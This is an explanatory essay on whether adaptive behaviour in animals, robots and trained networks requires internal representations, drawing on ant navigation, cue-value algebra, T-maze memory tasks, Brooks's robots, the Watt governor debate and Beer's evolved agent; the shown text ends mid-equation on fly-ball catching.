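# Whether adaptive behaviour requires internal representations, and how to tell acting from a model from reacting

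## What is being asked, and what do the words mean?

Psychologists, neuroscientists and engineers often explain the behaviour of an animal or machine by supposing that it contains representations, which are things inside it that stand for things outside it. Philosophers and scientists have long disputed whether successful behaviour requires representations, and the dispute now extends to trained artificial agents, whose insides researchers can inspect and alter.

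The question can be asked of a thermostat, an ant and a game-playing program. The thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. The ant, *Cataglyphis fortis*, lives on the bare salt pans of Tunisia. It wanders on a winding path until it finds food, then runs almost straight back to a nest entrance that is hard to see. It follows no scent trail. *How the desert ant Cataglyphis fortis uses its nest hill for homing* describes how the ant relies mainly on a sun compass and a step counter to update its position relative to the nest as it walks. The program is Othello-GPT, a neural network that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no rules and no picture of the board. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) reports that, at its best, 99.99% of the moves the program produced were legal.

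All three behave differently in different conditions. An observer may well ask which of them acts on a picture of the world and which merely responds to it.

That puzzle contains two questions. The general one is whether anything that fits its behaviour to its circumstances must have internal representations. A single device that does this without them would show that the answer is no. The practical question is how to find out whether a particular ant or network has them. It would remain open even then, because an animal may well have an internal map that a cleverer design could do without.

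### The terms

*Conditional action* is behaviour that varies with the agent's circumstances. The term describes only behaviour, so it applies to both the thermostat and the ant. *Reactive control* is one way of producing such behaviour. The agent's current sensory input determines its action, and no stored state stands for anything the agent is not sensing. A *policy* is the rule that maps what an agent has observed (and its goal, if it has been given one) to an action. An engineer may write the rule or training may produce it, and it is a policy however the agent carries it out.

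Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, use *internal state* as a neutral term for any measured state of a system, whether or not it turns out to be a representation. Examples are the activity of a patch of brain in a scanner or of the hidden units in a network. A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something else and that the system uses because it stands for that thing. Researchers disagree about what a state needs to qualify. *Content* is what a representation conveys or directs, and a representation can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied, because of its content. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, distinguishes indicative content, which informs (a cab is approaching), from imperative content, which is there to get something done (get out of the way).

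An *internal model* is structure inside a system that mirrors how some part of the world is arranged or changes. If it predicts what state follows from a given state and action, it is a *world model*. A system might have representations without having a model. For example, it might have a single state that stands for "warm" but doesn't mirror how anything is arranged.

### Correlation, use and error

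When people say that an ant or a network "represents" something, they may mean that an internal state correlates with the world, that the system uses this correlation, or that the state has content that can be wrong. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

Correlation is easy to define. The usual measure is mutual information,

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X), the entropy of X, measures how uncertain X is, and H(X|Y) measures how uncertain it remains for someone who knows Y. Suppose a room is cold half the time and warm half the time, so that H(X) is one bit. A metal strip that always bends left in the cold and right in the warm removes all the uncertainty, and so carries one bit about the room. The measure is symmetrical, which means that the room also carries one bit about the strip, and nobody wants to conclude that the room represents the strip.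 By this standard, Baker and colleagues point out, a person's heart rate represents their excitement.

Using information takes more than carrying it. Anyone who cuts down a tree can estimate its age from the rings, but, as Martínez observes, nothing in the tree reads them. Information can also be in a form that most parts of a system cannot use. Signals leaving the retina already contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process them much further before the identity is easy to extract. Even information that is easy to extract may go unused. Baker and colleagues take the case of a subject who judges the overall direction of a field of moving dots. Many parts of the nervous system may carry information about the directions of individual dots, but perhaps only a few of them contribute to the judgement. Neuroscientists made the case that one visual area of the brain,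 the middle temporal area (MT), does contribute by intervening on it in monkeys and finding that the monkeys' decisions changed.

Correlation cannot account for error. Suppose we reverse the thermostat's metal strip, so that it bends right in the cold and left in the warm, and change nothing else. The heating now runs in warm rooms, but the strip still carries exactly one bit about the temperature, so we can't tell from the mutual information that it is mistaken. Baker and colleagues make the same point with people who put on prism glasses and reach to the wrong side of things, although their visual states carry as much information as anybody's. Causation can't account for error either. If a red wall and a white wall under a hidden red lamp both produce the same inner state, and the state means whatever causes it, then it means "red, or white under a red lamp" and can never be false. A theory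 of content has to add a standard for which of the two the state is supposed to track.

Ants provide a good example of what looks like real error. *The balbyter ant Camponotus fulvopilosus combines several navigational strategies to support homing* reports experiments in which researchers picked up foragers that were ready to go home and put them down 50 cm to one side. The ants ran towards where the nest would have been had nobody moved them, for an average of 64 cm after a shift to the right and 38 cm after a shift to the left. Then they turned towards the real nest, presumably by landmarks. Ants displaced when they had little or no stored homeward direction left set off in more scattered directions but also got home, so the landmarks were good enough to steer by from the start. The first group had at first followed something else, which was no longer correct after the move.

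It is hard to describe that run without saying that the ant had its position wrong. Still, it can be easy to attribute error even to a simple device. If someone holds a match under a thermostat, the heating goes off in a freezing room. One could say that the thermostat's metal strip misrepresents the room's temperature, or that it responds correctly to its own temperature and the engineer put it in a bad place.

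Some philosophers doubt that representation requires the possibility of error. Harding, in a 2023 proposal for language-processing networks, requires that a state carry information, that the system use it for the task, and that the state could misrepresent. Yetman keeps close relatives of the first two conditions and drops the third, arguing that accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. A map of Toronto that gets only the highways right will serve a highway driver perfectly, and a driver who consistently misreads an accurate map will reliably go astray. That seems correct, but Harding's condition requires only that error be possible, and the highway map is wrong about the side streets whether or not anyone drives down them.

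### Why behaviour alone may leave the matter open

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine meant to show that even careful observation of what an agent does cannot establish what is inside it. He was arguing against the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge converses by teletype with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

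Suppose programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite. A judge types a sentence, A. A machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour is up. The machine answers sensibly whatever the judge types. Yet in Block's view it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because any intelligence in its replies is the programmers'. He compares it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other.

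The same construction works for action. A planner is a program that uses a world model to work out where each available act would lead and then picks the best one. Suppose a planner receives one of ten possible observations at each of twenty steps. We could run it beforehand on every possible sequence of observations, about 1.1 × 10²⁰ counting the shorter ones, and record what it does after each. A second machine that only looks up the sequence so far and performs the recorded act would then match the planner on every input. Yetman states the general principle that a look-up table can deliver any finite function that a system can compute by processing representations. Testing the two machines in a new situation would not distinguish them, because the table already has an entry for it.

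The obvious objection to Block's machine is that its table would be too large. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, exchanged at a hundred an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long exchanges, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That reply works against the claim, but it is much less useful for studying a real ant or network, whose memory is limited, because the size of the table it would need is then evidence about whether it uses one. *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) defends such tests on similar grounds, arguing that no memorizing machine could pass a Turing test. *Behaviorism and psychologism* instead disputes Block's inference. It holds that the machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic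 behaviour, so its inner workings aren't needed to explain it.

Real tables, unlike Block's, have gaps. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 gives no answer to 13 × 12. Li and colleagues looked for such gaps in Othello-GPT by retraining it on data with a quarter of the game tree missing. When they tested it on ordinary games, 99.98% of its moves were still legal, which would not have happened if it had relied on a list of memorized games. Yetman thinks such results make the table hypothesis highly implausible, but he grants that they do not by themselves prove that a system uses representations.

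The machine with the table is not a reactive controller, because to find its row it must keep a record of everything it has observed so far. A table-driven ant would need a record of its whole outward journey. That record would correlate with the direction of the nest, and the ant would use it. The thought experiment clearly shows that behaviour can look planned when no planning is happening at the time. Whether it also shows that behaviour can do without representation depends on whether the record counts as one.

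### How the dispute arose and who holds what

Behaviourists, who shaped psychology in the first half of the twentieth century, took a mental state to be a disposition to behave in certain ways. Chisholm and Geach influentially objected that mental states do not correspond one-to-one with such dispositions. Someone who wants an ice cream will reach for the cone only if they realize it is an ice cream and do not want something else more, so an account of the desire has to include other mental states.

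From the late 1950s a different programme took over, with Broadbent's work on attention, Newell, Shaw and Simon's on problem solving and Chomsky's on language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, its core idea was that the senses turn a stimulus into an internal symbolic expression, which rules then transform step by step into an output. This cognitive revolution made *representationalism* the standard position. Its defenders explain thought and skilled action by internal states that are about things, and by what the system does with those states. On this view, the displaced ant has a stored home vector that has become false.

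J. J. Gibson, who developed ecological psychology in the 1960s and 1970s, rejected nearly all of this. He denied that the senses deliver incomplete information that the brain must fill out by inference. As an animal moves, the light reaching its eyes changes in lawful patterns, and in Gibson's view those patterns already contain the information perception needs. Others raised different objections in the 1990s. Rodney Brooks built robots that navigated without a central model of their surroundings, and Tim van Gelder proposed replacing the computer as the analogy for the mind with the centrifugal governor, a pair of spinning weights that regulates a steam engine by opening and closing a valve. The *dynamical and ecological view* that resulted treats animal and environment as one coupled system and describes it with equations for how each part changes with the others. Its defenders expect to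 explain behaviour with such equations, using representations little or not at all.

*Enactivism*, which Varela, Thompson and Rosch launched in 1991, shares much of that outlook and holds that cognition arises from an organism's active dealings with its surroundings. Of its several strands, the radical enactivism of Hutto and Myin clashes most directly with representationalism. Dołęga, Roelofs and Schlicht (2018), in *Introduction*, summarize Hutto and Myin as holding that most animal cognition involves no representations, and that these appear only with language and the social practices around it. A radical enactivist can accept that the outward journey leaves a trace in the ant and that the trace steers the run home, but deny that the trace is true or false of anything.

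*Deflationism* keeps the word "representation" but requires less for something to count as one. Egan's *How to think about mental content* says that, on the received view, cognitive theories explain by appeal to states that have their content essentially, so a state with different content, or none, would be a different type of state. Deflationists reject that idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation*, Daniel Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational holder of them successfully predicts what it does, and that there is nothing more to having them.

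Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, which introduces a collection on representation in brains and AI, reports that there is still a marked lack of agreement about what the term means. Two contributors, Krakauer and Ramsey, argue that neuroscientists could gain much of the same benefit by calling a neural state a causal mediator instead of a representation. Two others, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, think the term's vagueness is useful while the science is unfinished. But this vagueness means that two researchers can agree on every measurement taken from an ant's brain and still disagree about whether the ant represents its nest.

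## When does acting on a condition pay, and what does it require inside the agent?

Acting on a condition has drawbacks, and an animal can sometimes do better without it. The jellyfish *Aglantha digitale* has touch receptors that set off an escape response, while some other jellyfish cannot detect predators at all. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, compare an animal that flees on a cue with one that lacks receptors and swims briskly all the time. The constant swimmer is harder to catch but wastes energy whenever no predator is near. The animal that responds to cues saves that energy, but it has to build and run receptors, which sometimes miss a predator.

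### When a cue is worth using

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith asked when it is best to be flexible and when it is best to be rigid in *Adaptive plasticity* (1996), a chapter of his book *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature*. Sober (1994), in *The adaptive advantage of learning and a priori prejudice*, considers an organism that meets a tiger. The organism can judge whether the tiger is dangerous by a cue, such as a wagging tail, or it can hold a fixed opinion about tigers.

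The algebra is short. Suppose a predator is present (state 1) with probability p and absent (state 2) with probability 1 − p. In state 1, fleeing gains a more than staying. In state 2, staying gains b more than fleeing. If we count the wrong act as zero, an animal that always flees averages pa and one that always stays averages (1 − p)b. Now add a cue that appears with probability h in state 1 (a hit) and f in state 2 (a false alarm). An animal that flees only when the cue appears averages

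pha + (1 − p)(1 − f)b.

This beats always fleeing if (1 − p)(1 − f)b is greater than p(1 − h)a, that is, if the animal saves more by rightly staying put than it loses through missed predators. It beats always staying if pha is greater than (1 − p)fb. Together, the two conditions are

(1 − h)/(1 − f) < (1 − p)b/(pa) < h/f.

The middle term compares the stakes in the two states, weighted by how often each state occurs. The outer terms depend only on the cue. If the cue is equally likely in both states, both outer terms equal 1 and no value lies between them. The gap between the outer terms widens as the cue becomes more reliable.

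If p = 0.3, a = 4, b = 1, h = 0.8 and f = 0.3, the middle term is about 0.58, which lies between 0.29 and 2.67, so the cue is worth using. The average payoff is 1.2 for always fleeing, 0.7 for always staying and 1.45 for the conditional rule. The rule gains 0.25 over the best fixed act, so it is a net benefit only if the machinery behind it reduces the payoff by less than that. Turner and colleagues derive the same condition with the metabolic energy the sensor uses included.

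A cue can be informative and still not be worth using. If missing a predator is much worse, so that a = 20, the middle term falls to about 0.12 and the animal should ignore this cue and always flee. But the cue might become useful again if the animal responded to weaker touches. In the model of Turner and colleagues, the animal flees when a touch is stronger than some threshold, and lowering the threshold raises both hits and false alarms. With the same receptors, a threshold low enough to give h = 0.98 gives f of about 0.75. Fleeing only when a touch exceeds this threshold then beats always fleeing by about 0.05. Such an animal flees from most harmless touches, so an observer could easily conclude that its receptors are poor when its threshold is in fact well adjusted.

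In *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*, Seth reports two requirements that Godfrey-Smith sets for cognition to have a role. Distant conditions that matter to the organism must vary, and their relation to conditions it can observe must be stable. The inequality reflects both requirements. If p is close to 0 or 1, a fixed act is usually good enough, and if h and f drift, an animal cannot rely on a rule that suited their old values.

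### What the information is worth

Average fitness over a single lifetime can mislead when a bad year strikes a whole population at once. Desert annual plants reproduce only once, and a lineage whose seeds all germinate in a drought dies out. Many such plants therefore hedge their bets, with some seeds germinating this year and others waiting. Because yearly growth rates multiply, selection favours the lineage with the highest average logarithm of fitness.

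Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010), in *The fitness value of information*, ask how much a cue adds to that long-term growth rate. In their simplest case there are two kinds of year, say wet and dry, and a plant survives only if it has developed the form that suits the year. The matching form has a fitness of 7 in a wet year and 3.5 in a dry one. If wet years have probability p and a fraction x of the plants develop the wet-year form, the lineage grows at the rate

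p log(7x) + (1 − p) log(3.5(1 − x)).

The best choice is x = p, whatever the two fitness values. The growth rate is then the rate under perfect foresight minus H(E), the entropy of the environment. A cue C reduces this loss to H(E|C), so it adds exactly the mutual information between cue and environment to the growth rate. With ten equally likely environments and no cue, a tenth of the plants survive. A one-bit cue narrows the ten environments to five, so a fifth survive. This doubles the number of survivors, which is one bit of extra growth.

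When the wrong form is worse but not fatal, mutual information becomes an upper limit on the growth a cue can add. In another of their examples, the wet-year form has a fitness of 5 in wet years and 1 in dry ones, while the dry-year form has a fitness of 1 in wet years and 3 in dry ones. If nine years in ten are wet, a plant without a cue should always develop the wet-year form. A perfect cue carries 0.47 bits of information but adds only 0.16 bits of growth per generation, because it changes what the plant does in only one year out of ten.

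The result assumes that all individuals in a generation face the same environment and observe the same cue, that each year is independent of the last, and that success is measured by long-term growth. It also ignores any fitness lost in detecting the cue. The assumption of a shared cue matters a good deal. *The adaptive value of developmental plasticity* (2011) finds that when individuals each make their own errors in reading a cue, lower reliability can select for a stronger response. The strategy may do well on average even if each individual predicts the environment badly.

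If its assumptions hold, the limit also lets us infer something about what is inside an organism from how fast its lineage grows. Suppose a lineage outgrows the best unresponsive lineage by 0.16 bits per generation. Its seeds can respond only to the part of the cue that gets into them, so we can apply the limit to that part. Some state of the seeds must therefore carry at least 0.16 bits of information about the coming year.

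### Is a useful cue already a representation?

Both derivations require a reliable correlation and a response to it. The jellyfish and the seed have these, so each carries and uses information about its surroundings. It is harder to say whether either represents anything.

The payoffs provide a standard of error, which correlation alone could not. If the jellyfish flees when a drifting weed brushes it, we can call this a false alarm, because the animal has lost b by fleeing. That loss comes from the act, and the algebra is the same whether the receptor's firing means "predator", "something touched me", "swim" or nothing at all. We can interpret the firing as a false signal that a predator was present, but the payoffs don't require that interpretation. Sober describes the organism that learns about the tiger as *believing* that the tiger is dangerous or that it is not, but a seed, which has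 no nervous system, can satisfy the same inequality.

Godfrey-Smith's environmental complexity thesis holds that the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with environmental complexity. According to Seth, Lawrence Shapiro suggested that we could use the thesis to decide when a behaviour calls for a psychological explanation and not just a physiological one, because a complex enough environment would require a psychological mechanism in the agent. Seth replies that selection acts directly on behaviour and that complex behaviour has no necessary link to a complex mechanism. The inequality supports Seth, since p, a, b, h and f describe the world, the payoffs and the cue, but not how the animal turns the cue into an act. An argument for representation needs a further requirement, and theorists disagree about what it should be.

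### When present input is not enough

So far the cue has been present when the agent acts. In a *T-maze*, the agent sees the cue earlier. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) describes a version for artificial agents, in which an agent starts in one of two hallways and walks to a junction. On the starting square, it observes which hallway it is in. After that, it observes only whether it is in a hallway or at the junction. The correct turn depends on the starting hallway and gives a reward of 4, while the wrong turn gives a reward of −0.1.

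A *memoryless policy* chooses each act using only the current observation. At the junction that observation is the same in both hallways, so the policy must turn up with the same probability, q, in both. If the hallways are equally likely, it succeeds with probability q/2 + (1 − q)/2, which is one half for any q, and its average reward is 1.95. An agent with one stored bit can set it at the start, read it at the junction and get a reward of 4 every time.

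A longer task doesn't necessarily need more storage. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an Endless T-Maze, a chain of corridors with a new cue at the start of each. One bit is still enough, but the agent has to overwrite it at each new cue. An agent that kept its first cue would do no better than chance in later corridors.

The general setting is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, in which what happens next depends only on the current state of the world and the agent's act, but the agent receives an observation that several states may share. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, show how badly a memoryless agent can do when just two states look alike. In each state, one act gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other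 state, while the other act gives −R and leaves it where it is. The acts swap roles between the states, so repeating an act that has just been rewarded brings a penalty.

Let R be 1 and let each step's payoff count for 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. An agent that can see the state earns a total of 10. A memoryless agent that always does the same thing earns at best −8, because it gains 1 and then loses 1 at every later step. One that chooses by coin toss at every step averages 0. A random memoryless policy can therefore beat every deterministic memoryless one, although randomness did not help in the T-maze. An agent that alternates between the two acts earns at least 8, but it needs one bit of memory to track which act comes next. All these gaps grow in proportion to R, so a memoryless agent's loss from confusing two states has no upper limit.

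Ambiguous observations impair learning as well as performance. In an example from Singh and colleagues, one observation reliably leads to a payoff two steps later and another does not, but both lead first to the same ambiguous observation. TD(0), a standard learning method, values each observation by the payoff that follows and the value of the next observation, so it gives the two earlier observations equal value.

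Michael Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm finds it quickly in every case. This is a worst-case result. Many partially observable problems have memoryless policies that do fairly well, and sometimes an agent's own movements make such a policy possible.

### Storing the bit outside the agent

In *Neuromodulation of Reactive Sensorimotor Mappings as a Short-Term Memory Mechanism*, Ziemke and Thieme (2002) tested a simulated wheeled robot with eight proximity sensors and two light sensors in a T-maze. The robot passed a light on its left or right and later had to turn towards that side at the junction. An evolutionary algorithm selected the connection weights of the robot's neural network over 1,000 generations. The network could switch to a new mapping from sensors to motors partway through a run, which gave it a form of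 short-term memory.

The robot never used this memory in the simplest maze. When the light was on the left, it followed the left wall to the goal. Otherwise it drove on until it faced the far wall of the junction, then turned right. Because the mapping from sensors to motors stayed the same throughout, only the robot's position and heading at the junction could reflect which side the light had been on.

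In a corridor with two lanes, the agent can move to the left lane if the cue is "left" and to the right lane if it is "right", follow the wall on that side, and turn towards that nearby wall at the junction. This succeeds every time, and it is reactive control because each act depends only on what the agent senses at that moment. The earlier proof that memoryless policies succeed half the time still holds for the narrow hallway, which has only one lane.

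When an agent chooses, its act can depend only on its current observation and its internal state. If it always turns correctly, these two together must carry the full bit of information about which cue appeared. The internal state must carry that bit if the observation is the same after either cue, but need not carry any of it if the agent has arranged for the observation to differ. The task therefore requires stored information but does not determine where the agent stores it. *The act of remembering* (2020) generalizes this point by treating memory as a part of the environment that an agent can read and change. If that memory is expressive enough, the best memoryless policy for the enlarged environment does as well as the best policy of any kind for the original one.

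Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, define an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees some other observation came earlier. A folded page guarantees that the reader once saw it unfolded. If an agent is next to the left wall only after a left cue, sensing that wall is an artifact of the cue. They prove that any history containing an artifact has at least one observation that can be dropped without losing information about what comes next.

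They also trained agents to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid, sometimes with a path visible on the floor. Simple learners with 16 adjustable weights per action earned more reward with the shortest path in view than learners with 64 weights earned without it. Calling that path the agent's memory seems a stretch, because the experimenters drew it and the agent had never taken that route. In another experiment, which is closer to the wall-hugging robot, the agent left a fading trail as it moved, and learners with 256 weights per action did at least as well as larger ones without a trail. But the number of weights measures how much an agent needs to learn the task, not what it must remember during a single run.

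Even memory inside the agent need not look like a stored picture of the cue. When Ziemke and Thieme required the robot to turn *away* from the light, a light on the right made the network switch to new connection weights, which produced left-wall following. In a harder maze with two lights and two junctions, the network switched once per run, and in three of the four light arrangements something other than a light triggered the switch. Ziemke and Thieme conclude that the new weights anticipate behaviour and could hardly represent the lights. This is a good argument against a stored stand-in for the light, but a weaker one against imperative content, because a state that directs the robot to turn left need not stand for the light that led to it.

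Moving an agent partway through the task can help show where it has stored the bit. If the wall-hugging agent is moved to the opposite wall, it will turn the wrong way at the junction, while an agent with the bit in its circuits will still turn correctly. The displaced balbyter ants kept to their old homeward direction, so whatever stored that direction had moved with them.

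## How much can be done by reacting to what is sensed now?

The robot that solved the T-maze by following a wall could use the wall beside it to guide the turn, so it did not need to remember the light. Critics of representation cite many other machines and animals that seem to rely only on what they can sense at the time.

### Two sensors and two wheels

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described some of the simplest in his 1984 book *Vehicles*. Picture a small cart with a light sensor at each front corner and a motor on each rear wheel. A wire runs from each sensor to the motor on the opposite side, and more light makes that motor turn faster. If the left sensor reads L and the right sensor reads R, the right wheel runs at speed kL and the left wheel at kR, so the cart turns left at the rate

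k(L − R)/w,

where w is the distance between the wheels. When a lamp is on the left, L is larger than R and the cart swings left until the two readings match. It also speeds up as the light gets brighter, so it rams the lamp.

If the wires run straight back instead of crossing, the cart turns away from the lamp and slows down as it gets farther away. If they run straight back and light slows the motors, the cart turns towards the lamp and comes to rest near it. Braitenberg gave these behaviours names such as fear, aggression and love, partly to warn that he expected people who saw only the behaviour to guess at a mechanism that was too complicated. He thought it much easier to invent a mechanism than to work one out from behaviour.

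The cart steers using the difference L − R, which correlates with the lamp's direction, but it keeps no record of where the lamp is. If someone switches off the lamp, both readings fall to zero and the cart with crossed wires stops.

### Brooks's layered robots

Many early mobile robots worked in stages. One program turned sensor readings into a model of the room, another used the model to make a plan, and a third carried the plan out. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, instead proposed dividing the robot into "activity producers" that run in parallel and each connect directly to the world through perception and action.

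His robot Allen had three layers. The lowest treated each sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle and moved the robot in the direction of the combined push. The second picked a new random heading about every ten seconds, and the third looked for distant open places and headed for them. A higher layer could override signals in a lower one, but the lower one kept running, so Allen went on dodging people while it explored. Another robot, Herbert, collected drink cans from offices. Its hand closed whenever something broke a beam of infrared light between its fingers, so the arm did not have to signal the hand that it had found a can, and a person could hand one to the robot.

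*Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) bases reactive behaviour on the principle that the world is its own best model. A stored model of an office goes out of date when somebody moves a chair, while the office itself is always current and complete. A robot that looks often enough can therefore do without the stored model.

This works for chairs within range of the sonar, but Allen's top layer also kept a running record of progress towards the chosen place. It measured that progress from the turning of the wheels, and corrected the heading when the lowest layer had steered around an obstacle. The desert ant keeps a similar record on a larger scale. Maja Matarić, in the same laboratory, gave a robot a stored network of landmarks so that it could return to places it had visited. Layered control therefore need not be purely reactive, although people often treat Brooks's robots as examples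 of both.

### Robots that walk to a cricket's song

A female cricket finds a mate by walking towards a male's song. In the 1990s Barbara Webb built robots to test whether a single simple mechanism could both recognise the song of the cricket's own species and locate it, instead of doing one and then the other.

A cricket has an ear on each foreleg, with an air-filled tube between them, so sound reaches each eardrum from outside and, slightly later, through the tube. At the wavelength of the male's song, the two arrivals combine so that the eardrum nearer the male vibrates more. Each ear then excites a neuron that fires when its activity reaches a threshold. The neuron with the stronger input fires first, and the robot turns to that side. The neurons need a short silence before they can be compared again, which the gaps between the song's syllables provide. The neurons don't recover in time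 if the syllables come too fast, and the robot gets few corrections if they come too slowly. The robot therefore best follows a song with the right syllable rate, although it has no separate part for identifying the song.

Webb's robot reached a loudspeaker playing cricket song and responded best to songs with suitable syllable rates. When two loudspeakers played the song, it went to one rather than getting stuck between them. The first version needed a slowed and simplified song, but Webb and her colleagues later built one that had a closer electronic copy of the cricket's ears and could follow a song with natural timing.

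Webb's robot shows that an animal could find its mate without a separate process for recognising the song, but real crickets evidently use one. In 2005 James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig reported experiments with females walking on a trackball, which measured very small turns. The crickets turned slightly towards any pattern of sound. After they had heard the right song for a few seconds, these turns became much larger, and they would then steer even towards wrong patterns inserted into the song. The recognition process therefore adjusts a reactive steering rule, and its effect outlasts the sound that triggered it.

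### Does the governor represent the engine's speed?

The centrifugal governor, van Gelder's analogy for the mind, controlled the speed of James Watt's steam engines. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. As the engine slows, they drop and open the valve.

In a 1995 paper, van Gelder contrasted this device with an imaginary computational governor. The computational one would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate the change needed in the steam pressure and the valve, make the change and start again. Watt's governor does none of this in steps. If θ is the angle between an arm and the spindle, its motion follows the equation

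d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r(dθ/dt).

Here ω is the engine's speed, n the gearing between engine and spindle, g the acceleration due to gravity, l the length of the arm and r the friction at the hinge. The first term swings the arm outwards, the second pulls it down and the third slows it.

The engine's speed therefore determines the arm's acceleration rather than its angle. The arm settles at the angle for which cos θ = g/(l(nω)²) only after the speed has been steady for a while. For an arm 30 cm long, this angle is about 34° when the spindle turns 60 times a minute and 62° when it turns 80 times. At any speed below about 55 turns a minute, the arms hang straight down. While the speed is changing, the angle lags behind it, and the valve is already changing the speed again.

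Van Gelder concluded that the angle does not represent the speed. Bechtel's *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) takes van Gelder's four arguments in turn. The first is that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replies that they do describe one, because they explain how the arms respond to the speed and how the valve responds to the arms, but the machine is simple enough to explain without using the word.

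Van Gelder's second argument is that correlation is not enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, but thinks the missing element is a user, and that the governor has one. The flywheel's speed cannot move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put information about the speed into a form the valve linkage could use. The third argument is that, because of the lag, the angle does not even correlate properly with the speed. Bechtel answers that a representation can be late and partly wrong. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, the alarms of an instrument built to detect radiation leaks still represent leaks, even though there has never been a leak and every alarm has been false.

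Van Gelder considered his fourth argument the deepest. The angle and the speed continuously determine each other, and he thought this relationship too subtle for the concept of representation to capture. Bechtel sees no reason why one thing cannot stand in for another while also affecting it.

Bechtel and van Gelder agree about the equation and about how the engine will behave. They disagree about what a state must do to count as a representation. Bechtel requires only that some part of the system use the state because of the information it carries. Van Gelder also requires the representational description to explain something that the equations leave out. Bechtel has the stronger argument about lag, since a speedometer that responds slowly still measures speed. But his standard would also count the bending strip in a thermostat as a representation, and he accepts that representations of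 this kind are very low-level. Anyone who calls the governor a clear case of control without representation has already rejected Bechtel's standard.

The governor also lets the engine settle at a slightly lower speed under a heavier load, because the valve has to open wider and the arms must therefore sit lower. Removing this error requires integral control, which adds up past errors.

### An evolved agent that catches circles

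An engineer designed the governor, so we know what its parts are for. Randall Beer wanted to study a controller that nobody had designed. His 2003 paper, *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, analyses a simulated agent that moves left and right to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. Seven rays measure the distance to whatever they hit, and each feeds a sensory neuron. The sensory neurons connect to five interneurons, which connect to two motor neurons. An evolutionary algorithm set the connection strengths and the neurons' other parameters.

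After 80 generations, the best agent averaged 97.08% on 10,000 random trials. It first moves to centre the object in its view, then scans back and forth beneath it, and then either settles under it or moves away. Beer tested other shapes and found that the agent relies mainly on width. The circle is 30 units wide and the diamond about 42, and the agent switches from catching to avoiding at a width of about 33.

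To find out how the agent tells circles from diamonds, Beer calculated the sideways speed that it would settle into if the object stayed at each point in its view. The object drives the agent towards it in some regions of the view and away from it in others. The regions that drive the agent away are larger for a diamond, because a wider object crosses the sensor rays at different places. The neurons take time to respond, so the agent overshoots the middle and scans. A circle ends up in a central region where the settled speed is zero, whereas a diamond is usually pushed out before it can be trapped. When Beer made the interneurons respond faster, the agent became much worse at telling the shapes apart.

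From this analysis, Beer predicted that the agent would mistakenly catch diamonds in two further ranges of width, both wider than any it had met during evolution. He tested it on such diamonds and found the mistakes at about the predicted widths. He had predicted the agent's errors without assigning content to any of its neurons.

Beer also changed the object from a circle to a diamond, or the reverse, partway through the fall. The agent could still change its response until very late, and it seemed to make and undo its decision several times. Beer found no circle detectors or corner detectors, and no evidence that any combination of interneurons stood in for the object's width. The agent's choice depends on width, so information about width must affect its motors somehow. But the effect is spread over the rays, the neurons and the agent's own movement, and Beer could not identify a single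 state that carried that information.

Beer stresses that his agent is not purely reactive. The same input can lead to different movements depending on the state of its neurons, which depends on what has happened before. He argues that non-reactive behaviour requires only internal state, and that few people would call every internal state a representation.

### How a fielder reaches a fly ball

The same dispute arises over how people catch a high ball. A baseball outfielder has to run to where the ball will come down, often from many metres away. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* describes the original explanation, due to Saxberg, in which the fielder perceives the ball's initial speed, direction and angle, uses them to simulate its flight internally, and runs to the predicted spot.

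*Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball* (McLeod and Dienes, 1996) describes three balls launched at 45° towards a fielder 45 m away. Launched at about 22, 24 and 26 m/s, they land 5 m in front of the fielder, at the fielder's feet and 5 m behind, respectively. After 840 milliseconds the three flights have barely separated, but most competent fielders are already running the right way. It is hard to see how they could tell so early which way to run.

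In 1968 Chapman had pointed out a simpler method. Let α be the angle at which the fielder looks up at the ball. Suppose the ball travels horizontally at speed u, stays in the air for a time T and meets no air resistance. At time t its height is (g/2)t(T − t), and its horizontal distance from the landing point is u(T − t). For a fielder standing at the landing point, dividing one by the other gives

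tan α = gt/(2u),

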